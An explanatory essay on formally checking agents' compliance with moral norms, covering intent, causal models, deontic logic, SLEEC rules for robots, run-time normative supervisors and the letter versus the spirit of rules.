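# Checking whether an agent complies with moral norms by representing intent formally

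## Norms, conduct and two kinds of intent

A moral norm is a statement that an agent must, must not or may act in a certain way under certain conditions, and conduct complies with a norm when it meets the norm's requirements. People judge compliance every day without formalism, but logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make the judgment exact. They write the norm in a formal language, describe the agent's conduct in the same language, and then prove or compute whether the conduct complies. They do this partly out of interest in moral judgment itself and partly because software agents now act for people, and someone has to check whether those agents follow the rules.

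For some norms a description of the outward act is enough. For others it isn't. Suppose a traveller asks two villagers whether the bridge ahead is safe. It is not; the beams are rotten. Ruth tells the traveller that it is safe, because she has crossed it for years and has heard nothing about the beams. Karl tells the traveller the same thing in the same words, but Karl has heard about the beams from the carpenter and wants the traveller to believe something false. Karl has lied and Ruth has not. (A village rule against vouching for a bridge one has not inspected would catch them both, and nobody would need to ask what either was thinking.)

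*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a speaker lies by telling another person something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. What Ruth tells the traveller is false, but she believes it, so she does not lie. Whether Karl lies depends on his belief and intent, so he would still be lying if the traveller laughed and took the ford instead, or if the carpenter were wrong and the bridge were sound.

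Some philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to be believed. Their standard example is a witness who gives untruthful testimony out of fear of the defendant's associates, but doesn't intend the judge or jury to believe it. They hold that the witness is still lying, and on the simplest version of their view, making an untruthful statement is enough. So anyone who formalises the norm against lying must first choose a definition, which determines whether the check must establish only what the speaker believed or also what the speaker intended.

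For software, the choice of whether to include intent in a norm has sometimes depended on whether intent seemed definable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mentions a definition of lying for language models that omits intention because its proposers thought intention had no clear definition for such systems. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead adopts a definition of deception that requires intent, so a system that, like Ruth, misleads by accident does not count as deceptive.

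### Two things called intent

The word "intent" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. It can mean the agent's intention, which is the outcome the agent acts to bring about. Karl, for example, intends the traveller to believe that the bridge is safe. It can also mean the purpose of the norm, which is the state of affairs or value that the norm exists to protect. The norm against lying plausibly exists so that people can rely on what others tell them. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark that scores artificial agents on moral dilemmas, uses the word in this second sense. A score of 1 on a norm means maximal alignment with "the norm's intent", for instance minimal harm. For a prohibition, the score is 1 minus a measure of how far the agent's behaviour shows the forbidden pattern, so the agent's reasons do not affect it.

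A third villager, Jon, knows about the beams and also wants the traveller to think the bridge is safe. He truthfully says that the miller drove a cart over it this morning, but doesn't mention that the beams cracked under the cart. Philosophers call such a remark a palter, and it is not a lie under the traditional definition because Jon believes what he says. All three villagers leave the traveller with a false belief, so all three defeat the norm's purpose, but only Karl breaks the norm as worded. Jon would therefore pass a check based only on the wording, while even Ruth would fail one based only on the outcome. Most people would want the verdict to be that Karl and Jon did something wrong and Ruth made a mistake. Reaching it requires knowing both the norm's purpose and what each villager was trying to bring about.

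A norm's purpose and an agent's intention are both hard to identify. The purpose is often unwritten. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) remark in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* that legislators may have ethics in mind when they establish norms but only sometimes consider moral values explicitly. The agent's intention has to be distinguished from related concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future (to finish a book by June), the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. On the traditional definition of lying, the norm against it concerns the intention with which someone speaks.

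A person can do something intentionally without aiming at it. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the household intentionally, although he pumps to earn his wage and neither intends nor wants the harm. Formalising "intentionally" in a norm as a condition on the agent's aims therefore changes the norm.

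### Rocha Costa's moral system

Checking compliance requires a formal norm and a description of the conduct, and often the agent's intention, the norm's purpose, or both. It does not require proof that the norm is good. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) explains that researchers who study normative multi-agent systems (how rules and expectations shape the behaviour of interacting agents) typically stipulate that a set of norms is moral and call behaviour moral insofar as it complies with them. This at least gives clear criteria. An agent that merely learns to collect reward lacks them, since the only justification available for its decisions is that they maximised the reward.

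Norms by themselves do not yet make a moral system, which also needs rules for judging conduct. Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa, in *Moral Systems of Agent Societies*, a paper for the workshop *Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents* (2016), proposed a formal structure for one. The model was the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's account of legal systems, and da Rocha Costa likewise describes how a moral system hangs together and leaves the content of its norms open. The system has four types of proposition:

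- Moral norms have the forms prohib(Ag, Cnd), oblig(Ag, Cnd) and permit(Ag, Cnd). Agents of the class Ag must not, must or may perform conduct of the class Cnd.
- Moral facts have the form prfrm_t(ag, cnd): agent ag performs conduct cnd at time t.
- Moral judgments have the form asgn_t(ag, mfct, mv): at time t, agent ag assigns to the moral fact mfct a moral value mv, which is either praise or blame.
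- Moral judgment rules connect the other three.

The rule for praise runs as follows, with ag_i as the judge and ag_j as the agent under judgment:

```
if   cmpl(cnd, mnrm) and prfrm_t(ag_j, cnd)
then allowed[ asgn_t'(ag_i, prfrm_t(ag_j, cnd), praise) ]
```

If the conduct complies with the moral norm mnrm and ag_j performs it at time t, then ag_i may praise ag_j for it at any time t'. The rule for blame is the same, with "not cmpl" in place of "cmpl" and blame in place of praise. Both rules permit a judgment but do not require one.

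Suppose a bystander, Ines, blames Karl. She can do so only if the rule for blame already belongs to the rules she has adopted. Having judged, she updates her moral model, which is her own record of agents, norms, judgment rules, facts and judgments: she enters Karl among the agents, his statement among the facts and her blame among the judgments. Blaming is itself a piece of conduct, so the miller may go on to praise or blame Ines for it. The miller keeps a separate moral model and may hold different norms, and da Rocha Costa speaks of a moral conflict where one rule permits or obliges what another forbids. (Judgments in the system also, strictly speaking, concern the class of agents to which the judge takes someone to belong.)

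Everything here depends on cmpl, the relation of complying, which da Rocha Costa acknowledges in a footnote is left formally undefined. That is a reasonable choice for a paper about the structure of moral systems, but it means Ines has to find out some other way whether Karl complied before she can use the system to work out what she may do.

It is also not obvious how to fill the gap. As written, cmpl takes only a conduct and a norm. If the conduct is "telling the traveller that the bridge is safe", Ruth and Karl perform the same conduct, and cmpl must return the same result for both. One can describe Karl's conduct more fully, as "telling the traveller something believed false in order to mislead", or give cmpl a further argument for the agent's state of mind (da Rocha Costa allows additional arguments in the formulas). Both options require someone to find out first what Karl believed and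 wanted.

If complying with a prohibition just means not doing the forbidden thing, Ruth complies with the norm against lying while she eats breakfast, and the rule for praise lets the whole village praise her for it. A villager obliged to warn travellers breaks that norm by staying silent, but the rule for blame applies only to conduct that someone performs, so silence has to count as something the villager performs. One can read the various methods for checking compliance as rival definitions of cmpl.

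### The garage fire as a causal model

A definition of compliance that considers what an agent was trying to bring about needs a way to represent what acts bring about and what would have happened otherwise. Causal models provide this with a set of variables and equations that describe how the variables depend on each other. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the equations determine.

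Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance payment. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Their graph of the case has arrows from Bob's decision to the payment and to the car. The equations below are one simple way to specify these relationships, with the burning of the garage added as a separate step. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *D* is Bob's decision to light the fire, *G* the burning of the garage, *I* the insurance payment and *C* the destruction of Alice's car. The exogenous variables *P* and *N* represent whether Bob holds a valid policy and whether the car stands next to the garage.

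- *G* = *D*
- *I* = *G* × *P*
- *C* = *G* × *N*

If Bob lights the fire when *P* = 1 and *N* = 1, then *G*, *I* and *C* are all 1. If he leaves the matches in the drawer, all three are 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as overriding the equation for one variable and leaving the other equations unchanged. To find what would have happened if the car had somehow survived the fire, we replace *C* = *G* × *N* with *C* = 0 and solve again. The table shows this case and some others, all with *P* = 1 and *N* = 1.

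| Case | *D* | *G* | *I* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob lights the fire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob does not light it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob lights it; intervention sets *C* to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob lights it; intervention sets *G* to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob does not light it; intervention sets *I* to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Saving the garage costs Bob the insurance payment, but saving the car costs him nothing. In the last row Bob has his money and the garage still stands, because intervening on the payment can change only what the payment causes, not whether there was a fire. This may look odd, since someone who merely learned that the insurer had paid would infer that there had been a fire.

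The first two rows also support the claim that Bob's act caused the loss of Alice's car, since the car would have survived if he had not lit the fire. This simple test fails when there is a backup cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy clearly shattered the bottle, even though it would have shattered without her throw. The definition of causation they use handles this by holding fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, and then removing Suzy's throw by intervention. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause.

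A causal model can describe the world or what an agent believes about the world, and Ward and colleagues allow both readings. The difference matters for foresight. If Bob thinks Alice has driven to work, *N* is 0 in his model and 1 in the world, so the destruction of her car is an accident. Ruth makes the same kind of mistake at the bridge, because the beams are sound in her model.

### Ends, means and foreseen side effects

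The equations represent the payment and the loss of Alice's car in the same way. Bob's fire causes both, and he foresees both, but they relate differently to his reasons for lighting it. The payment is his end, and burning the garage is his means, which he chooses only because the insurer pays for it. The loss of the car is a side effect that he foresees but does not light the fire to cause. Ward and colleagues record part of this distinction in their graph by adding Bob's utility, a number for how well things go by his own standards, with an arrow to it from the payment but none from the car. Formal definitions of intention start from there and depend on what Bob would otherwise have done.

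These distinctions are much older than causal models. Jeremy Bentham drew them in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, using the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while out hunting. Bentham keeps the shot and the death the same and varies only Tyrrel's state of mind. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred and for no further purpose, the death was "ultimately" intentional, meaning it was an end. If he killed the king to rob the body, the death was "mediately" intentional, meaning it was a means. If he aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the death was "obliquely" intentional. If the danger never occurred to him, the death was unintentional.

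Bentham counts a foreseen side effect as obliquely intentional. Ward and colleagues aim to capture what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only outcomes the agent desires, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. They contrast it with indirect intent, which also includes almost certain side effects. In the case of Bob and the car, a norm against intentionally destroying other people's property is broken under indirect intent but not under direct intent. Indirect intent is not quite the same as Bentham's oblique intent, either. Tyrrel's shot was as likely to hit the stag as the king, so hitting the king was far from almost certain, but Bentham still counts it as obliquely intentional. Whoever writes the norm therefore has to decide whether side effects count and, if so, how likely they must be.

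The narrow reading does not excuse Bob. Many people think the difference between means and side effect matters morally. Under the principle of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* states that being unintended is not enough to make a harm permissible. The good must also be in proportion to the harm, which is why a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain. Bob's end was to collect insurance money for a fire he lit himself, which does not meet this condition.

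## Writing norms about acts and checking behaviour against them

Many norms concern only what an agent does. A program can compute cmpl, a relation da Rocha Costa leaves undefined, for these norms if someone has written the norm as a formula and recorded the agent's conduct in the same vocabulary. The formulas are usually in deontic logic, the family of logics with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission.

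O(p) means that p is obligatory, F(p) that p is forbidden and P(p) that p is permitted. Logicians usually take obligation as basic and define F(p) as O(¬p), an obligation that p not happen, and P(p) as ¬O(¬p), the absence of that obligation. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, contrasts this weak permission with strong permission, which someone has to state and often makes an exception to a norm. A village with no rule about whistling permits it weakly. If the village closes its bridge at night but puts up a sign letting the doctor cross, the doctor has a strong permission.

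The standard definitions of the operators use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds are ideal, meaning that everyone in them does what the norms require. O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, F(p) if it holds in none, and P(p) if it holds in at least one. O(p) can be true while p is false, because the actual world need not be ideal. Any logic of norms needs this feature to represent violations.

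Standard deontic logic is the simplest system built on this picture. It adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If p is obligatory, and it is obligatory that q holds if p does, then q is obligatory.
- O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory.

These principles have some odd results. Someone who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it, because every world in which the letter is posted is a world in which it is posted or burned. This is perhaps tolerable, since burning the letter still breaks the duty to post it. A more serious problem arises once somebody has already done wrong.

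### Chisholm's neighbours

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963 with four sentences about a man whose neighbours need help:

1. The man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four can be true together, and none of them follows from the others. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only when someone has broken another duty. The most direct translation into standard deontic logic is this:

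```
1.  O(go)
2.  O(go → tell)
3.  ¬go → O(¬tell)
4.  ¬go
```

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(tell) by the first principle, and lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬tell). The second principle rules out both holding at once, so four sensible sentences produce a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction in this logic, they also imply that the man has a duty to do every act, however harmful.

Moving the operator in one conditional to match the other removes the contradiction, but it makes one of Chisholm's sentences redundant. If we write sentence 2 as go → O(tell), to match sentence 3, it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. "If he goes, he ought to insult them" would follow for the same reason. If we instead write sentence 3 as O(¬go → ¬tell), to match sentence 2, it follows from line 1 alone, because he goes in every ideal world and the condition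 "he does not go" never holds there.

The semantics divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones but does not rank the non-ideal ones. A man who has stayed at home is in a non-ideal world, and he needs to know which non-ideal worlds are less bad.

Conditional deontic logics therefore rank the worlds. They write O(A|B) for "given B, A is obligatory", and on a common reading this is true if A holds in the best of the worlds where B holds. Suppose the best worlds are those where the man goes and tells, the next best are those where he stays and says nothing, and the rest are worse. Then going is obligatory, telling is obligatory given that he goes, and silence is obligatory given that he stays, without contradiction.

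Deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional one still requires care. Neufeld describes two ways to do it. Factual detachment infers O(A) from O(A|B) and the fact that B. Deontic detachment infers O(A) from O(A|B) and O(B). A logic that accepts both without restriction brings back Chisholm's contradiction, because deontic detachment yields a duty to tell and factual detachment yields a duty not to tell. Someone checking an agent's conduct needs factual detachment in particular, because the agent's next act has to start from the agent's actual situation.

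Defeasible logics take another route, in which further information can withdraw a conclusion. The defeasible deontic logic that Neufeld uses consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. In its notation, Chisholm's case could look like this:

```
fact:  ¬go
r1:    ⇒O go
r2:    go ⇒O tell
r3:    ¬go ⇒O ¬tell
```

Rule r1 has no condition, so it yields O(go). Rule r2 does not apply, because the man has not gone. Rule r3 applies and yields O(¬tell). So the man has failed in one duty and still has another, as in the English sentences. Neufeld similarly defines a violation as something that the theory proves obligatory but cannot prove to be the case.

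The ranking settles conflicts between norms. One rule may forbid speeding while another requires it of a parent driving a dying child to hospital, and whoever writes the norms ranks the second rule higher. Strong permissions are represented as defeaters, rules that block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. The language also has constitutive norms, under which one thing counts as another. For instance, opening a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy, so a general prohibition on violating privacy can apply to a particular keystroke.

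### Norms about sequences of events

A duty to warn travellers before they reach the bridge concerns the order of events, which temporal logic has operators to express. In linear temporal logic, a formula describes a whole history as a sequence of steps. G(p) means that p holds at every step, and X(p) means that p holds at the next step. A norm that requires p whenever q holds is written G(q → p).

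G(p) is false if p fails even once, but a duty remains a duty after someone breaks it, so G(p) cannot mean "p is obligatory". Neufeld proves that no other temporal formula can express this obligation either. Suppose some formula meant "p is obligatory" and were true of exactly the histories that comply. Its negation would mean that p is not obligatory, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it, and the negation would be true of every history. Any history that complied with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

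A temporal formula can still describe the conduct that complies with a norm, even though it does not state the norm. Neufeld gives an algorithm that produces such formulas from defeasible rules. It tests every combination of basic facts for violations, then writes a formula requiring the agent to avoid the combinations that violate a norm. Take a norm to save electricity when a room is empty, where having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The two basic facts (the room is empty, the lights are on) give four combinations, and only having the lights on in an empty room violates the norm, so the output is G(¬(on ∧ empty)). With *n* basic facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the amount of computation grows exponentially. The formula also omits the goal of saving electricity, so later readers have to guess why the rule exists.

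### SLEEC rules for a drone and a dressing robot

Norms for real machines tend to have exceptions and deadlines, and the people who know the norms are often not logicians. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, present a language for such people. They call its statements SLEEC rules, after the five adjectives in the title. One of their examples is a drone that looks for fires at a warehouse and films what it finds:

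```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
    unless personNearby then GoHome
    unless temperature > 35
```

CameraStart, SoundAlarm and GoHome are events. The other two terms are measures, whose values the drone can read at any time. If the camera starts with nobody near, the drone must sound its alarm. If a person is near, a loud alarm would be antisocial, so the drone must fly home instead. If the temperature is also above 35 °C, the rule requires nothing, because there is probably a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy. A later "unless" overrides any earlier one.

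A tool translates each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra, which is a notation for the sequences of events that interacting systems can go through. A special event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time, here a second. Consider a rule that requires the alarm within two seconds if the camera starts near a person. Its translation works as follows:

1. The process waits for CameraStart. Until then the alarm may sound or not.
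2. When CameraStart occurs, the process reads personNearby before any time passes. If nobody is near, it returns to step 1.
3. If somebody is near, the process lets at most two tocks pass before SoundAlarm.
4. Once the alarm has sounded, the process returns to step 1.

The meaning of the rule is the set of traces, or sequences of events, that this process can produce.

The tool checks whether two rules conflict by running their processes side by side and making them agree on every event they share. FDR, a model checker, then searches for a state in which nothing more can happen, except perhaps the passage of time. One rule forbids the drone from going home for five minutes after it sounds the alarm, since its operators may be standing there. Another requires it to go home within one minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C. FDR finds the conflict and produces an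 example. The battery becomes critical at 20 °C, and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the one-minute limit is reached and the drone must go home, but the first rule still forbids it.

The check for redundancy compares sets of traces. A rule is redundant if another rule excludes every trace that it excludes. For example, a rule that requires the alarm at some point adds nothing to a rule that requires it within two seconds.

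The last step compares the rules with a model of the machine. Engineers draw the control software as a diagram of states and transitions, and a tool turns the diagram into tock-CSP. The machine conforms to a rule if the rule allows each of the machine's traces, ignoring events that the rule does not mention. The measures must also have the same values in both. The drone failed this check on the five-minute rule. In the trace that FDR returned, the drone starts its camera near a person and sounds the alarm, the battery becomes critical one second later, and the drone goes home.

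Five experts in fields including law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote most of the rules for the drone and for a robot that helps an impaired person dress. Getir Yaman and colleagues added a few more. The experts then confirmed that every conflict and redundancy the tool reported was real.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
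| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after repair | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design violated | 1 | 1 |

The final check took 14 seconds for the drone and just over 14 minutes for the robot. Long deadlines greatly slow the search for redundancy, because the measures can change at every tock. With all 21 robot rules and deadlines eight times as long, the search did not finish in six hours.

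Most of the rules never reached that final check, because they mention things that the modelled machines cannot do. The drone failed the five-minute rule at first and passed later because the experts changed the rule, not the design. The rule now applies only if the battery is charged, which seems sensible. The drone still violated the rule that it must sound the alarm, and not go home, if its battery is critical while a person is near and the temperature is very high. Its software did not check again for people before it left.

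One of the robot's rules says that if the user abandons dressing, the robot should get agreement to try again within two minutes and otherwise call for support, unless the user does not want that. The engineers had separately required the robot to complete a support call within one minute of a fall. In the violation that FDR found, the user falls and also abandons dressing. The formal version of the dressing rule then forbids a support call for two minutes, to leave time for the agreement, so the robot cannot meet both requirements. A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, and the proposed remedy was to relax it. But the English rule does not obviously tell the robot to delay help after a fall. A close reading of the counterexample shows that the prohibition comes from the translation, in which a rule that is waiting for one event blocks the others it mentions.

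### From principles to requirements

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) includes these checks in a longer process for AI agents. Developers first list what the agent can perceive and do. Together with lawyers, ethicists, users and others, they then choose the principles that apply and find a measurable proxy for each. The proxy for respect for autonomy, for example, is the user's assent. This leads to SLEEC rules, which the developers check against each other, build into the agent and then verify. If any stage fails and cannot be fixed, they cancel the agent, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a positive outcome.

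Their example is a robot that cares for a person at home. One rule requires it to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if the person is lying on the floor, but forbids a call for four minutes if the person does not assent. Suppose the person falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must then call by the third minute, but it may not call until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute, which also gives the person's refusal less effect.

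The pairwise method can miss problems that involve a whole set of rules. A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the entire set into first-order logic, and its users also state which harms the rules must prevent and which functions must remain possible. It detects that the care robot's rules are too restrictive because the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. The repair limits the ban to people who respond but do not assent, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

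Verification then catches a design that finishes fetching ingredients before it deals with a fall, because the call comes five minutes after the fall and the rule allows four. Calinescu and colleagues also propose guardrails for the finished agent. These apply the rules while the agent runs, and developers can update them without retraining it.

### Checking a learning agent while it runs

Neufeld's normative supervisor also works at run time, and it needs no model of the agent. It supervises a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards how valuable each action is in each situation and then picks the most valuable one. In one of Neufeld's test games, a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. The merchant is supposed to be a pacifist:

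- It must not enter a dangerous area.
- If bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate.
- Handing over its goods counts as negotiating.

The merchant cannot reach the market without crossing at least one dangerous area. Later it can choose between another dangerous area and a safe detour. We want it to cross the first area, hand over its goods there, and then take the detour.

Temporal logic could not express this. A formula for full compliance requires the merchant never to be in danger, so the merchant never leaves the area around its home and the duty to negotiate has no effect. A formula for weak compliance allows a breach if the merchant then negotiates, so the merchant walks through both dangerous areas, pays off the bandits each time, and the duty to avoid danger has no effect. Weak compliance works for norms where fulfilling the second duty makes up for breaking the first, as with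 some legal penalties. Neufeld finds that it fails for contrary-to-duty obligations that only make a breach less bad, and more generally for deadlocks, in which every available act violates some norm. A history either satisfies a formula or it doesn't, so the formula can't be used to count how many norms the agent broke.

Norms about actions are also hard to express if the formula can mention only states. Suppose a driver must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. The formula "the car is swerving now and is not swerving at the next step" is also true if the other driver recovers and nobody sounds the horn.

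The supervisor avoids these problems by going back to defeasible deontic logic. At each step of the game it does the following:

1. It translates the current situation into facts, such as "bandits are attacking".
2. It adds the norms as rules.
3. For each action open to the agent, it adds the supposition that the agent takes that action, and a theorem prover derives what follows. Anything that comes out as obligatory but not as true is a violation.
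4. It removes the actions that lead to violations. If that would remove all of them, it keeps those with the fewest.
5. The agent takes whichever remaining action it values most.

When the bandits attack, the merchant is already in a dangerous area, so every action involves at least one violation. Fighting adds a second, because the merchant also fails to negotiate. Handing over its goods adds none, so the supervisor allows only that action. In Neufeld's experiment, the merchant behaved as intended. It crossed the area it could not avoid, gave up its goods and later took the safe route.

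Counting violations is a crude way to identify the lesser evil, since a killing and a broken lunch appointment each count as one. Neufeld's remedy is to add an extra rule for an important norm so that breaking it counts twice, which means someone has to choose the norm's weight. The supervisor also looks only one step ahead, so an agent that complies at each step can still reach a state where every possible move is a violation. In a small version of Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts, the supervised agent became worse at winning, probably because the maze had few safe places.

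The prover also adds computation, because it has to run once for every available action at every step. Neufeld also built a faster version that usually runs the prover once per step, but it cannot handle some ordinary norms, such as a duty that either of two acts would fulfil. It would have to make both acts obligatory, and since the agent can do only one thing at a time, each obligation would forbid the other act.

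### Ruth and Karl again

Suppose the village adopts a SLEEC rule for its bridge: when a traveller asks about the bridge, do not say within the next minute that it is safe, unless it is sound. Ruth and Karl produce the same trace, so both break the rule. Neufeld's supervisor would also derive the same conclusions about both. Treating them alike is right for a norm against giving travellers false information about the bridge, but wrong for the norm against lying, because only one of them lied.

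One can replace the soundness of the bridge in the rule with a new measure, believesSafe. Ruth then complies and Karl does not. But while the drone has a thermometer to measure the temperature, neither method provides a way to determine what a villager believes. A program that stores its beliefs and goals explicitly might be able to supply them. Belief is also not enough under the traditional definition of lying, which requires the speaker to intend the traveller to believe the falsehood.

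*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) illustrates this dependence with a short program that ranks possible acts by the ethical properties they violate, starting with the most important property. Protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks a false answer above a true one, and it can still report the lie as a violation of truthfulness. Unlike a SLEEC rule, the norm against lying needs no "unless", because the exception follows from the ranking. If two acts violate the same properties, the program reports that it cannot decide between them.

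But the program relies on a true-or-false input called "deliberate_lie" rather than working out whether an answer is a lie. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their reasoner cannot establish that such labels fit the real situation. Someone would have to enter "false" for Ruth and "true" for Karl before the program could judge the two villagers.

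## Representing what a norm is for

A formula that leaves out a norm's aim, like the one about lights in an empty room, causes no problems as long as following its wording serves that aim. But sometimes an act breaks the wording without hurting the aim, or follows the wording and defeats the aim. Lawyers call this a conflict between the letter and the spirit of a law, and a checker can detect it only if someone has also written down the aim.

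The standard example comes from a 1957 Harvard lecture by H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, who imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, where a judge can simply apply the rule, and a penumbra of debatable cases, where the judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

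Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on purpose. We exclude a noisy car without thinking about the rule's purpose only because both plausible purposes, quiet and the safety of people strolling, give us reason to exclude it. But suppose some local patriots want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Because the truck still works, it seems to be as much a vehicle as any car, but on its pedestal it won't make noise or run anyone over.

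The rule can be written with or without its purpose:

```
wording:  vehicle(x) → F(enter(x))
purpose:  less_safe(x) ∨ (noisy(x) ∧ ¬safer(x)) → F(enter(x))
```

The first formula bans all vehicles from the park. The second bans from the park anything, whether or not it is a vehicle, that would make people there less safe, or that would disturb the quiet without making anyone safer. The second formula therefore ranks safety above quiet, a ranking that Hart's rule does not contain.

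The first formula also needs a definition of "vehicle". *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code* (Blackman, 2010) takes one from American federal law, which defines a vehicle as any contrivance that people use, or could use, for transport on land. The truck is therefore a vehicle even on its pedestal, but a drone is not, because it flies.

| Case | Vehicle? | Safety | Quiet | Verdict by wording | Verdict by purpose |
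|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | yes | worse | worse | forbidden | forbidden |
| Ambulance fetching a collapsed jogger | yes | better | worse | forbidden | permitted |
| Truck on a pedestal | yes | same | same | forbidden | permitted |
| Wheelchair | yes | same | same | forbidden | permitted |
| Loud drone | no | same | worse | permitted | forbidden |

The two versions agree only on the car. The ambulance is allowed in because safety outranks quiet; if quiet ranked higher, its siren would keep it out. The result also depends on whose safety counts. An ambulance taking a short cut through the park to a patient across town makes people in the park slightly less safe, so the second formula forbids it. The wheelchair is on Blackman's own list of things the federal definition covers. That definition settles what the word means, but hardly anyone would want the resulting verdict.

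Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the truck is not an ideal example, because someone could avoid the conflict by saying that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Fuller gave a clearer example, a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger is guilty under the statute's wording, but if its purpose is to stop people from using the station as lodgings, only the man with the blanket is guilty.

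Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether people judge rule violations by a rule's wording or its purpose. In the first of four studies, 272 volunteers, most without legal training, read about a restaurant that banned dogs to prevent nuisance to customers after one had run around barking. They then judged cases such as a stuffed dog, or a live dog so quiet that people mistook it for a toy. Across the studies, both wording and purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken a rule, but wording counted for more. Purpose had more influence on spontaneous judgments than on analytic ones. So a checker meant to reproduce ordinary judgment would need a formula for the rule's wording, another for its purpose, and a way of weighing them.

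### Choosing norms by the values they serve

Serramia and colleagues bring in purpose when someone is choosing which norms to adopt. Their method is for a policymaker who has a list of candidate norms and some moral values. Each value consists of two functions. One gives a score from −1 to 1 for how praiseworthy it is to perform an action, and the other gives such a score for not performing it. Whether a norm promotes a value then depends on the action that the norm regulates:

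- An obligation promotes the value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip.
- A permission promotes it if the action is good to perform.
- A prohibition promotes it if the action is bad to perform and good to skip.

Here is how this could work for the park, with invented scores. The number before each slash is the score for performing the action, and the number after it is the score for not performing it.

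| Action | Safety | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car through the park | −0.7 / 0.5 | −0.8 / 0.6 |
| Driving an ambulance to a patient | 0.9 / −0.9 | −0.6 / 0.4 |

Prohibiting cars promotes both quiet and safety. Prohibiting ambulances promotes quiet but demotes safety, so a policymaker who gives safety enough weight should let ambulances in.

The chosen set of norms must also be sound, meaning that no two norms in it are incompatible and none is redundant. Serramia and colleagues use the example of agents who find garbage in their way. The candidate norms are a permission to kick it aside, an obligation to clean up garbage that blocks the way, and an obligation to clean up all garbage in sight. The wider obligation makes the narrower one redundant, and the permission to kick is incompatible with cleaning, so a sound set can contain only one of the three. In the park, a ban on all driving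 is incompatible with a permission for ambulances, so the ban would need to apply only when there is no emergency. An optimisation program then searches for the sound set that best serves the values.

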